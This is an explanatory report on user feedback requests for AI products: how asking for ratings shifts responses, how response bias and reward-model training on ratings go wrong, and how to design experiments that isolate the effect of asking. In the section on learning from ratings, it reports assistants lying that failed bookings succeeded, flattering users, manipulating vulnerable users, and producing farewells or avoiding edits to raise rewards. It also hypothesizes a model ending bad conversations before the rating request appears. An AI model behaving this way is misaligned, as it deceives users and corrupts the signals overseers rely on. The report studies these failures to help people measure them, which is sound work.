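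The experiments do not test this distinction directly, and the face and text tasks also differed in length and in whether the system gave reasons for its choices. People who corrected the program's choice of subject were fixing objective errors, since each passage clearly came from one kind of textbook. If objectivity were enough to reduce trust, they should have trusted the program less than people who gave no feedback, but there was no sign of this. Effort may matter more, since changing the subject takes much less work than redrawing boxes, but the groups were too small to settle the question.

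If the memory explanation is right, a thumbs rating should do little to make mistakes more memorable, because a thumbs-down takes no more effort than a thumbs-up. A form that opens after a thumbs-down for users to describe what went wrong would be more like the face task.

### When reporting a mistake takes extra work

Extra work can also make people report fewer mistakes. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures and knew which were wrong. Some participants, chosen at random, had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it.

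People who had to supply a correction marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy was about the same (68%, compared with 66% for the others). The effect was small, but a company counting complaints would have concluded that the system was better when complaining took more work.

The same thing could happen in an AI product that opens a form after a thumbs-down but not after a thumbs-up. Users who have seen the form may avoid the thumbs-down next time. The score would then rise without any improvement in the product. This is an inference, because the experiment's participants could see from the start whether they had to supply a correction.

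Beck and colleagues also tested whether early errors affect later judgments. They made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, but this barely changed how people judged the next seven. However, participants could check each figure against a table on the same screen. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often has nothing to check the answer against, so earlier impressions may have more influence.

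### Rating to get something different

Some users rate items to change what a system gives them next. In interviews for *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021), one person described clicking thumbs-down because the music service would then skip the song and never play it again. Other participants rated things out of habit, to express a reaction, without trying to influence anything.

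In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether people rate differently depending on what they think a rating will do. They built a music player with buttons to like, dislike and skip songs, and analyzed the behavior of 657 people over two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so only the instructions differed.

At the start, the researchers told some participants that an algorithm would learn their taste and recommend music to them at the end. They told the others that the study was about what music people like in general. Before the second session, each participant also received one of three instructions, again at random:

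- The algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes.
- The algorithm would pay more attention to how long they listened to each song.
- They should use the player as they would use a service such as Spotify, with no information about the algorithm.

In the second session, people who were told that likes and dislikes mattered to the algorithm rated an average of 11.7 songs, while those told that listening time mattered rated 6.4. People told nothing about the algorithm rated about three fewer songs than the first group and about three more than the second.

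The instructions had less effect on how long people listened. The average time spent on a song did not differ significantly among the three groups. People told that listening time mattered seemed to vary it more from song to song, perhaps staying longer with songs they wanted more of and leaving others sooner, but this difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons.

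Promising personal recommendations had a clearer effect on listening. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't and skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds. They also spent less time on each song. The researchers interpret this as listeners giving up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm more.

Participants may have been trying to do what they thought the researchers wanted, but Cen and colleagues argue that this cannot explain all the results. People who heard that listening time mattered rated fewer songs, although their instructions did not mention ratings. The promise of recommendations also led people to use controls that the researchers had not mentioned, such as pausing and moving around within a song.

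Another result is harder to reconcile with their interpretation. If people rate songs to steer an algorithm, information about how it works should matter most to those who expect recommendations from it, since they have something to gain. The researchers found no strong evidence of this. They suggest that people assume from experience with other services that likes matter most, regardless of the instructions. It is also possible that the instructions simply drew attention to the like buttons and the promise of recommendations made people more active in general.

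Afterward, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to the algorithms of other services or hide things from them. About 47% described adapting their behavior to influence future recommendations, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These percentages are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, and the share it counted as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across ten separate sessions.

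One respondent, for example, gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they loved the band and wanted to hear similar music. Another sometimes withheld a thumbs-up from a song they liked so the service would not fill their feed with similar artists.

### A rating as a report and an instruction

Cen and colleagues describe the difference with a simple model. A user receives a piece of content, Z, and responds with some behavior, B, such as listening to the end or clicking "like". U(Z, B) is how much the user gets out of that response. A user who ignores the future chooses the B that makes U as large as possible right now. A strategic user chooses responses that maximize the expected total over all T rounds:

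total = U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

A strategic user believes that each response they give affects the content they see later, so a response that is worse for them now can be better overall. With only one round, they behave the same as a non-strategic user, but over more rounds their response to a song also depends on what they think the algorithm will do with that response.

A strategic rating is therefore partly an instruction. A thumbs-up means "Give me more like this" as well as "I liked this." The two usually agree, but they conflict when someone hates a song by a favorite band and still wants to hear more of the band's music.

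The same conflict could arise with an AI assistant. Suppose 100 users rate a long answer, and the 70 who are satisfied give it a thumbs-up. The company then tells users in its feedback request that ratings help personalize future answers. Fifteen of those 70 found the answer useful but want shorter ones in future, so they now give it a thumbs-down. The favorable share falls from 70% to 55%, although nobody is less satisfied. The new ratings are a worse measure of whether the answer helped, though they may better reflect the length people want.

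The wording of a request for ratings can change the ratings even if the same people answer. Ratings are also hard to compare across products, or across versions of one product, if users believe different things about what their ratings do.

*Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, and 159 said that contributing to AI development was one reason they gave feedback. These users may still rate honestly, but they are considering the future system as well as the answer in front of them.

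### The lack of direct evidence from deployed assistants

Searches of computer science preprints found no experiment that randomly varied requests for thumbs ratings or survey responses in a deployed AI assistant and then measured later use or ratings. Companies may have run such tests without publishing them, and the searches may have missed published ones.

Some published experiments come close to testing how giving feedback affects users. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a test of a new recommendation method on a randomly chosen 5.1% of a video app's main traffic, which tracked satisfaction questionnaires and seven-day retention. *Leveraging Interesting Facts to Enhance User Engagement with Conversational Interfaces* (2024) describes a test in which a commercial voice assistant offered interesting facts in 150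 conversations and not in 300 others. Average ratings were 40% higher with the facts, and conversations were 37% longer.

Both teams changed the product and used feedback to measure the result. With much the same setup, either team could have tested the effect of asking for feedback by keeping the product the same and varying which users they asked.

The closest comparison between people who were asked for ratings and people who were not comes from a small laboratory study, *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025). Participants answered 30 science questions, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI assistant. After each question, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Other participants did the task without the trust question so that the researchers could check whether the question itself affected people.

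| | Rated their trust | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 61.9% | 60.2% |
| Switched to the assistant's answer after disagreeing with it | 48.6% | 49.9% |
| Followed the assistant when it was wrong | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| Did not follow the assistant when it was right | 40.7% | 42.0% |

The two groups relied on the assistant about equally, even though one of them had rated it 30 times. This is some evidence that repeated questions don't have a large effect on how people use advice. But the researchers typically recruited only about 30 people per group for this task, so they could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. It is also unclear whether they randomly assigned people to receive the trust question.

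Weaker evidence comes from *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), a study of decisions about meals for people with diabetes. One group of 18 people had to enter their confidence in their own answer and their estimate of the AI system's confidence. Their trust did not change significantly. They reported less trust and comfort than a group that received written explanations from the system, but the explanations could have caused that difference.

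Tests in real products also have to separate the effect of a feedback request from the effect of what happened just before it. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), an observational study at Apple, found that people waited longer to use an assistant again, or used it less, after an unhelpful response. Users also learned to change the scope and wording of what they asked for. If a product requests feedback mainly after failures, users who see the request will probably return less often even if the request has no effect.

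Participants in the laboratory experiments had to give feedback to complete a paid or credited task, so the results don't cover users who ignore a request or leave because of it. The Honeycutt experiments took between 11 and 24 minutes on average, too short to show whether irritation builds up over weeks or an early reaction fades. They also collected feedback on every output, which may exaggerate the effect of an occasional rating. A company therefore can't use the drop in trust among people who corrected face boxes to estimate how a thumbs-up/down request affects its own users. The evidence doesn't even establish whether such a request makes them more or less likely to return.

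## What happens when a model learns from the ratings

Distorted ratings may lead a company to misjudge its model. If the company also trains the model on those ratings, the distortion can change how the model behaves, and the changed model then affects the next set of ratings.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose a company asks some of its chatbot's users for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and trains the chatbot on the replies.

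1. A user writes a message and the model answers.
2. A rule decides whom to ask, for example everyone whose conversation reaches a fifth reply. Selection starts here, because the company never asks users who gave up earlier.
3. The request appears. Measurement reactivity enters at this point, even for users who ignore the question.
4. Some users reply. This is where response selection enters. Reactivity can also affect the rating itself, for example if users rate strategically because they believe their thumbs teach the system.
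5. The company turns the replies into a reward signal. It often does this by training a reward model, a second model that predicts how users would rate an answer. The reward model can score answers that nobody rated, so a few users' ratings can influence what everyone receives.
6. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its models write responses to a prompt, the reward signals score them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.
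7. The updated model has the next round of conversations. Different users may now reach the request, reply to it or react to it, so the biases in the second round can differ from those in the first.

A bias in the ratings harms training when it favors one kind of answer. If users rarely rate a clarifying question but often praise the finished answer that follows it, a model may learn to skip the question. A rating request that lowered every rating by the same amount would do no harm, because training depends on which answers score higher than others.

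### Weighting each rating by its chance of arriving

The standard correction for response selection gives more weight to ratings from people who seldom reply. In inverse-propensity weighting, each rating counts as one divided by the probability of observing it, which statisticians call its propensity. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied this method to recommender systems, which learn from ratings that people choose to give. For N users, the formula is:

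estimated average = (1 / N) × sum over observed ratings of (rating / probability of observing that rating)

If a certain kind of user replies 20% of the time, each reply from that group counts five times, which on average makes up for the four in five who don't reply.

Suppose a company asks 1,000 users for a rating, and asking lowers the share who are satisfied from 70% to 66%. As in the earlier 1,000-conversation example, 20% of satisfied users and 15% of dissatisfied users reply.

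| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Satisfied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody were asked | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| After the request | 660 | 340 | 66% |
| Ratings received | 132 | 51 | 72% |
| Ratings after weighting | 132 / 0.20 = 660 | 51 / 0.15 = 340 | 66% |

Even with exactly correct weights, the estimate is 66%, not 70%. Weighting estimates the ratings the company would have received if everyone it asked had replied, but it can't estimate how satisfied the same people would have been without the request, because everyone who gave a rating had been asked for one.

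In this example, the raw score of 72% is closer to 70% than the corrected score of 66% is. Response selection raised the score by 6 points and reactivity lowered it by 4, so correcting only for selection increases the error from 2 points to 4. The two effects could also shift the score in the same direction, and then weighting would help.

The calculation is the same however often the company asks for ratings, but the figure it needs depends on how often it asks. If it asks in about one session in 200, as Claude Code does by default for some customers, the 70% applies to nearly all of its sessions. If it asks everyone every time, 66% is its users' actual satisfaction, provided the request changed their opinions and not only what they report.

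### Why companies rarely know the right weights

The company in the example knows that 183 of the 1,000 people it asked replied. To find the reply rate among satisfied users, it would have to divide the 132 replies from satisfied users by the total number of satisfied users, which it is trying to estimate. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) makes the general point that when the chance of replying depends on the rating itself, a company can't work out the reply rates from the ratings it receives, because it never sees the ratings of people who didn't reply.

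Very different levels of satisfaction would produce the same 132 favorable and 51 unfavorable ratings:

| Satisfied users who reply | Dissatisfied users who reply | True satisfied share |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 42.5% | 88% |
| 20% | 15% | 66% |
| 33% | 8.5% | 40% |

Without further assumptions, the company can only calculate limits on the share of people who were satisfied. If all 817 people who did not reply were dissatisfied, the share is 132 / 1,000, or 13.2%. If they were all satisfied, it is (132 + 817) / 1,000, or 94.9%. The gap between the limits always equals the share of people who did not reply. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that developers using the coding assistant Cider Chat used the thumbs buttons on only about 0.6% of turns. For ratings that sparse, the limits would be more than 99 percentage points apart.

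Schnabel and colleagues give a formula for the missing reply rates. For satisfied users, it is:

reply rate among satisfied users = (satisfied share of replies × overall reply rate) / satisfied share of all users

The first two quantities come from the ratings. Schnabel and colleagues get the third from a small separate sample in which people do not choose what to rate. One of their datasets comes from a music service that asked 5,400 users to rate ten randomly chosen songs as well as the ones they had picked.

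An AI company could imitate this by choosing users at random and paying them enough that almost all of them answer. But these users would also have been asked for their opinion, so if being asked lowers satisfaction to 66%, the sample would show about 66%, and weights based on it would reproduce that figure. Payment or a longer questionnaire might also change opinions, making the sample a poor guide even to users who see the ordinary request.

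Wrong weights can cause large errors. If the company thought 25% of satisfied users replied when only 20% did, it would estimate 528 satisfied users from 132 ratings and report 53% satisfaction. Rare replies also make the estimate unstable. If only one in 1,000 people in some group replies, each rating from that group counts 1,000 times, so a single careless tap can move the score.

Rough weights can still be better than none. When Schnabel and colleagues deliberately made their estimated weights worse, the weighted estimates were never less accurate than the unweighted ones. On the music data, weighting cut the mean squared error in predicting ratings of the randomly chosen songs from 1.89 to 0.99. These tests assumed that a listener's opinion of a song was the same whether or not the listener rated it, an assumption that reactivity would violate.

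Two newer methods try to avoid the need for a random sample. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong use a language model to estimate each user's satisfaction from the conversation, including users who gave no rating. They assume that, among equally satisfied users, these estimates are unrelated to whether someone rates, but they don't assume that the estimates are accurate. In tests based on real customer-service conversations, this narrowed the limits by about 89%.

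The second method corrects the reward model itself. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, observe that people often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a reply in a casual chat, however much they like it. For each answer, their method estimates whether the user liked it and whether the user was likely to act on that opinion. An uncopied answer then counts as partly liked and partly disliked instead of as a failure. The correction is unbiased only if both estimates are right. Wang and colleagues tested it on existing ratings, hiding some of them according to a rule they had chosen, so they knew the true ratings, which a company with real users wouldn't. The method also treats a user's opinion as fixed, so like ordinary weighting, it cannot correct for the effect of being asked.

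### When users reward agreement

Ratings from every user would still be a poor training signal if people gave high ratings for the wrong reasons. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, before the best-known case of this problem at a large company. They repeatedly trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

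In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement. When the researchers then had only 2% of these users reward it, the assistant learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged them and behaved normally with almost everyone else.

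Filtering the training data helped in some settings and backfired in others. When another model removed conversations it judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of making them. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, often showed little change in the trained models.

These experiments show that a model trained on ratings can learn to manipulate people when manipulation earns better ratings, but they don't establish how often that happens with real users. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble and describe some of the simulated reactions as unrealistic.

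Less than six months later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it was too sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably made the problem worse.

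Before the release, OpenAI had run A/B tests, which randomly give some users the new version and others the old one. The small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It launched the update because of the favorable results from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

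OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also said it would treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI's A/B tests used thumbs ratings as one of their measures, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A test that uses the same kind of rating as training can't easily reveal a flaw in that rating. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will score better in both training and testing. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier that week, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

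The GPT-4o case shows that users' ratings favored agreeable answers, but not that asking for ratings caused this bias. OpenAI reports no comparison between users it had asked and users it hadn't, and people may reward agreement just as much when they volunteer a rating.

A later analysis of Claude conversations also found that users can approve of answers that may not be good for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that weren't their own or act against their values. Among conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk of these outcomes had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users choose whether to give feedback, so those who didn't may have felt differently.

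### Accuracy and approval

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) avoided this selection problem by having its participants rate the assistant. Naveed and Fain compared four versions of the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and a baseline version had no special instructions. They randomly assigned each of 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the versions.

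The researchers measured accuracy separately by asking factual questions and then repeatedly challenging the model's answers. The four versions had similar general knowledge but differed greatly in how well they resisted pressure.

| Version | Correct after pressure | Respect, out of 5 | Satisfaction, out of 5 | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 3.66 | 3.76 | 3.73 |
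| Baseline | 59.6% | Significantly higher | 4.41 | 4.26 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 4.47 | Significantly higher | No significant difference from baseline |

The mildly sycophantic version was correct 44.7% of the time, and people found it more respectful and satisfying than the version that put accuracy first. A company that used satisfaction as its only reward would therefore push the model away from the most accurate version. Correcting for which users choose to rate would not help, because the gap appeared among participants who were all supposed to give a rating.

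Training on the ratings would not necessarily have pushed the model toward extreme sycophancy, because people did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline, which was already quite agreeable. In a second experiment, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly across versions.

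The study also doesn't show that people preferred wrong answers, because they rated discussions of opinion and never saw the factual questions used to score accuracy. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how readily it agreed, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. Because every group gave ratings, the study can't show whether rating the assistant changed anyone's opinion of it.

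### When users rate at the end of a conversation

The timing of ratings can distort what a model learns as much as their content can. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models for Meta's AI chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, heart icons that users can add to a reply by holding a finger on it. Users volunteer these ratings, and only about 0.1% of replies received one.

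The team trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, counting every reply without one as a negative example. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score predicted the change in how often users gave hearts, with a correlation of 0.95. The team then trained a new chatbot on this score and on separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and compared it with a version trained only on the other two scores.

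In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them. Its replies were more cheerful, but it said "bye" in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.72%, and sometimes tried to end conversations when there was no reason to. It asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Helpfulness fell by 16% on the team's own measure.

People had often given hearts as they were leaving, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. A reward model that treats silence as disapproval mixes two things:

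chance of a heart = chance that the user likes the reply × chance that a user who likes it gives a heart

Suppose 80% of users like a plain answer and 1% of those give it a heart, so it gets a heart 0.8% of the time. If the same answer ends with a goodbye, only 70% like it, but 2% of those give it a heart because they are leaving, so it gets a heart 1.4% of the time. Training would favor the goodbye even though fewer users like the answer with it.

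A second team at Meta found similar problems with thumbs. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained reward models to predict several user reactions, including thumbs, and concluded that these were unsuitable for direct optimization, for four reasons:

- Thumbs arrive late. Users often skip a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the reward model prefers long answers to useful questions.
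- Many thumbs come at farewells, when flattery and thanks are common. The reward model therefore rewards flattery.
- The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down differs by task. Romantic role-play and image generation, for example, have different ratios, so a reward model can predict ratings by recognizing the task without judging the answer.
- The reward model pays too much attention to how happy the user already seemed earlier in the conversation.

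Version 12 showed how training on a flawed reward can go wrong. A reward model based on conversations with users scored Version 12's answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, when the usual range was 50% to 65%. On internal test conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. In a seven-day A/B test, the share of days on which people used the characters barely changed (up 0.05%), and usage among people who used them fell by 2.9%. The model had also started to use far too many emojis.

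Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to training the model too hard on a reward that was reliable only for familiar kinds of answers. They cite the failure as one reason not to train directly on user reactions, but they don't specify how much thumbs ratings contributed to version 12. The failure is therefore clearer evidence about overtraining on a reward model than about thumbs ratings.

Meta then gave user reactions a smaller role. Its main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of answers. For one part of the training data, the team had models write several answers to each message and kept the best, ranking them partly by predicted thumbs-up ratings and the predicted chance that the user would continue the conversation. The team also began treating a win rate above 65% on its own reward model as a warning sign. Later versions improved again, and version 14 raised the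 two measures of use by 8.8% and 11.2%.

The project also shows how quickly a reward model can go out of date as the loop repeats. Meta trained one on careful comparisons that skilled annotators had made up to September 2024. It matched the annotators' choices on 72.5% of that month's batch, but on only 56% to 58% of each of the next three batches, where guessing would give 50%. Estimates of which users reply to a rating request could become outdated in the same way, because each new model changes the conversations in which people decide whether to rate.

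Neither Meta study tested feedback requests, but both are relevant to them. A request that always appears at the end of a session would collect ratings when thanks and goodbyes are most common. This could reduce response selection but worsen the bias toward farewells.

### Can a model learn to influence ratings?

A model can exploit a rating system without understanding it, because training makes any habit that happens to bring better ratings more common. This happened with real users in Meta's heart experiment, where the trained model produced more of the farewells that people tend to give hearts. The experiment did not show that the farewells caused the 28% increase, since the model's tone also became warmer. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation, where tone may matter most.

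Models can also learn to avoid being judged. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on signals from how people use it. At one point the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. These signals came from users' behavior rather than requested ratings, but thumbs-down ratings could create the same incentive.

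Meta's reward model undervalued clarifying questions because users seldom gave them a thumbs-up, while Cursor's reward let its model avoid a penalty by asking them. Whether a model learns to ask too few questions or too many depends on which outcomes the company rewards, penalizes or ignores.

Only simulations have shown a model learning to pick out particular users and manipulate them into giving better ratings. Williams and colleagues found this with simulated users whose feedback the researchers had designed. The GPT-4o update flattered real people, but OpenAI did not report that the model had learned which users were easiest to win over.

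A model could learn to control who receives a feedback request, though this is still conjecture. Suppose a chatbot asks for a rating after its fifth reply, and training penalizes a thumbs-down but ignores conversations with no rating. Of 100 conversations, 60 are going well and 40 badly. If all of them reach the fifth reply and equal shares of both groups answer, 60% of the ratings are favorable. If the model learns to end half of the bad conversations before the fifth reply, only 20 of them reach the request, and the favorable share rises to 60 out of 80, or 75%, although no user is more satisfied.

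To learn this, the model would need training that connects its earlier replies to what happens several turns later. Both Meta teams trained their models one reply at a time, which makes long-range strategies harder to learn, although a model could still learn to say goodbye, since that takes only one reply. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns and found it unstable, with no significant increase in harmful behavior compared with one or two turns. Better training methods could remove that obstacle.

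A model might also learn to ask for a thumbs-up itself, but only when the user seems pleased. None of these studies tested that. A company could look for either habit by tracking how many conversations reach the rating request and how often the model mentions ratings. In the example, the favorable share rises by 15 points, but the number of conversations that reach the request falls from 100 to 80.

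## Experiments that separate the request from the product

Companies usually compare two versions of a model with an A/B test. If users of both versions receive the same feedback requests, the test can't show what the requests do, because it includes nobody who went without them. It measures this:

measured difference = difference between B and A without requests + (effect of the request on users of B − effect of the request on users of A)

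If asking for ratings has the same effect with both models, the comparison between them is fair, but the company still doesn't learn whether the request helped, did harm or did nothing. If the effects differ, the company can't tell how much of the measured difference comes from the model. More users or a longer test would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't separate the request's effect from the model's.

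### The request holdout

A request holdout is a randomly chosen group of users who receive no feedback requests. Building one takes four steps:

1. Assign each user at random to the request group or the holdout before any request can appear. Assigning by account keeps people in the same group across sessions and devices.
2. Switch off every request for the holdout and leave everything else alone, including the thumbs buttons.
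3. Record the same outcomes for everyone from data the product collects anyway, such as return visits or cancellations.
4. Compare everyone in the request group with everyone in the holdout, whether or not they saw or answered a request.

The last step preserves the random assignment. Dropping users who ignored the request would bring back response selection, as it did in the financial-services study.

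Many users in the request group may never see a request, for example because the product asks only after the fifth reply. If 40% of users get that far and the request lowers their return rate by 2 points, the full groups differ by only 0.8 points, which takes about six times as many users to detect as a 2-point difference would. The company can avoid much of this increase by recording when it would have asked each holdout user, then comparing only users who reached that point in either group. It should count from the first time each user reaches that point, because the first request may affect who reaches it again.

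LinkedIn has run something close to a request holdout. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019) describes how LinkedIn randomly divides members into buckets and makes one bucket eligible for an in-app survey each week, with everyone else as a comparison group. The surveys caused "consistent short-term business metric drops", which disappeared in the longer term if LinkedIn left enough time between surveys. One likely reason is that the survey replaces an article or advertisement and pushes other content down the screen. The paper does not report the size of the drops.

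The rotation also limits what LinkedIn can learn about lasting effects. Once every bucket has had its turn, the comparison group is mostly people who were eligible for earlier surveys. A lasting effect would then be present in both groups, so the difference between them would shrink even if the effect never wore off. A permanent holdout avoids this problem. But if people in the holdout saw requests before it began, the comparison measures the effect of stopping requests, so measuring the effect of never asking requires new users.

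A holdout measures the combined effect of the request, including the interruption. A company could separate the question from the interruption by showing a third group a tip of the same size at the same moment. The difference between the tip group and the group that sees no message is the effect of interrupting people, and the difference between the request group and the tip group is the effect of asking for a rating instead of giving advice.

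### Crossing the request with the model version

To test whether rating requests distort a comparison between two models, a company can randomly assign each user to one of the models and, independently, to receive requests or not. This two-by-two design produces four groups. In this invented example, the score is the percentage of users who return the following week.

| | Version A | Version B | B minus A |
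|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 70 | 71 | +1 |
| Request | 69 | 66 | −3 |
| Effect of the request | −1 | −5 | −4 |

The request costs version A one point and version B five. The interaction is the difference between those effects:

interaction = (66 − 71) − (69 − 70) = −4 points

An ordinary A/B test that requests ratings in both groups would produce only the "Request" row, and the company would choose version A, even though version B is better without requests. This could happen if version B fails less often but more noticeably, and the request draws attention to the failures.

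The better choice depends on what share of users the company will ask for ratings after the launch. If that share is p, version A's return rate is 70 − p and version B's is 71 − 5p. The two rates are equal when p is 0.25, so version B is better if the company will ask fewer than a quarter of its users.

The outcome must be something the company can observe without asking users. If the scores were satisfaction ratings, the "No request" row would contain only volunteered ratings, and comparing them with solicited ones would mix differences in who responds with the effect of the request. Return visits and completed tasks avoid this problem, but some people return because the first answer failed, and someone has to decide what counts as a completed task. If a person or a language model judges completion from transcripts, the company should first remove the request and any reply to it so that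 the judge can't tell which group the user was in.

The company should also decide in advance whether it expects an interaction, meaning that one treatment changes the effect of the other. *Consensus Statement for Protocols of Factorial Randomized Trials*, a reporting guideline for health trials that combine treatments in this way, recommends that researchers state this in their plans. Some of these trials are meant to test for an interaction, while others use the design only to test two treatments with one set of participants.

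### The Solomon four-group design

The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a related design for studies that measure people before and after a treatment. Researchers randomly decide who gets the treatment and, separately, who gets the first measurement, and then measure everyone at the end. For an AI product, the first measurement could be a rating request while everyone still uses the old model, and the treatment could be a switch to a new model.

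| Group | Early request | Model afterward | Final request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | New | Yes |
| 2 | No | New | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Old | Yes |
| 4 | No | Old | Yes |

Each comparison of final ratings answers a different question:

- Group 3 minus group 4 is the effect of the early request on later ratings of the old model. In *Promoting coping competence for psychological stressors in nursing training*, a study of stress training, the equivalent comparison estimates how practice and memory affect scores on a repeated test.
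- Group 1 minus group 2 is the effect of the early request on later ratings of the new model.
- Group 2 minus group 4 is the effect of the new model on users who had no early request.
- Group 1 minus group 3 is the effect of the new model on users who had one. An ordinary test that surveys everyone before and after would measure only this.

The interaction is the last difference minus the one before it. If it is zero, the early request did not distort the comparison between models.

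*Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) reviewed ten studies that used this design outside the laboratory. The clearest interaction appeared in a Norwegian study that trained students to teach their peers about sex. Some students first completed an 80-item questionnaire. Six months later, the researchers asked those who had been sexually active before the study whether they had used a condom the last time they had sex.

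| | Questionnaire first | No questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 51 of 73 (70%) | 21 of 49 (43%) |
| No training | 76 of 148 (51%) | 69 of 133 (52%) |

Among students who had completed the questionnaire, condom use was 19 points higher with the training than without it, but among those who had not, it was 9 points lower. The Norwegian researchers thought the questionnaire had made the training work better by making students reflect on their own behavior.

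The interaction of about 28 points is very uncertain. The group sizes imply a 95% interval from about 7 to nearly 50 points, even before allowing for similarities between classmates. After a year, the differences between the groups were smaller and no longer statistically significant.

By contrast, in a study of cervical cancer screening among Cherokee women, home visits raised attendance by 6 points among women whom researchers had interviewed first and by 13 points among the rest, but the difference between these effects was not statistically significant in the reported test. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there were too few good studies to say whether early measurements bias trials.

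The Solomon design has two weaknesses for studying rating requests. Everyone receives the final request, so the design can't measure that request's effect. The final ratings also come only from people who answer. Most of the ten studies obtained final answers from more than two thirds of participants, while an AI company may hear from a few percent of its users. If the early request changes who answers the final one, the groups' ratings can differ even if nobody's opinion has changed. A company can avoid both problems by measuring the outcome from the product's logs. It then doesn't need the final request, which leaves a two-by-two design with an early request.

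### Carryover between sessions

A company could also choose at random in each session whether to ask for a rating. This produces far more random assignments than choosing once per user, but the estimate can be wrong if a request also affects later sessions, an effect called carryover.

Suppose users complete 80% of their tasks without rating requests, and each request lowers completion by 4 percentage points in that session and by another 4 in the next. Users who see a request in every session complete 72%, a loss of 8 points. Now suppose the company tosses a coin in each session to decide whether to show a request. Half of all sessions then follow one with a request, which lowers average completion by 2 points in sessions with and without requests alike. Users complete 74% of tasks in sessions with a request and 78% in sessions without one. The company therefore measures a loss of 4 points,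 half the loss that constant requests cause.

Assigning by user avoids this error because all of a person's sessions get the same treatment. Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, give two reasons why YouTube often keeps each user in the same group. Switching between groups can disorient users, and some experiments study the effect of weeks of exposure.

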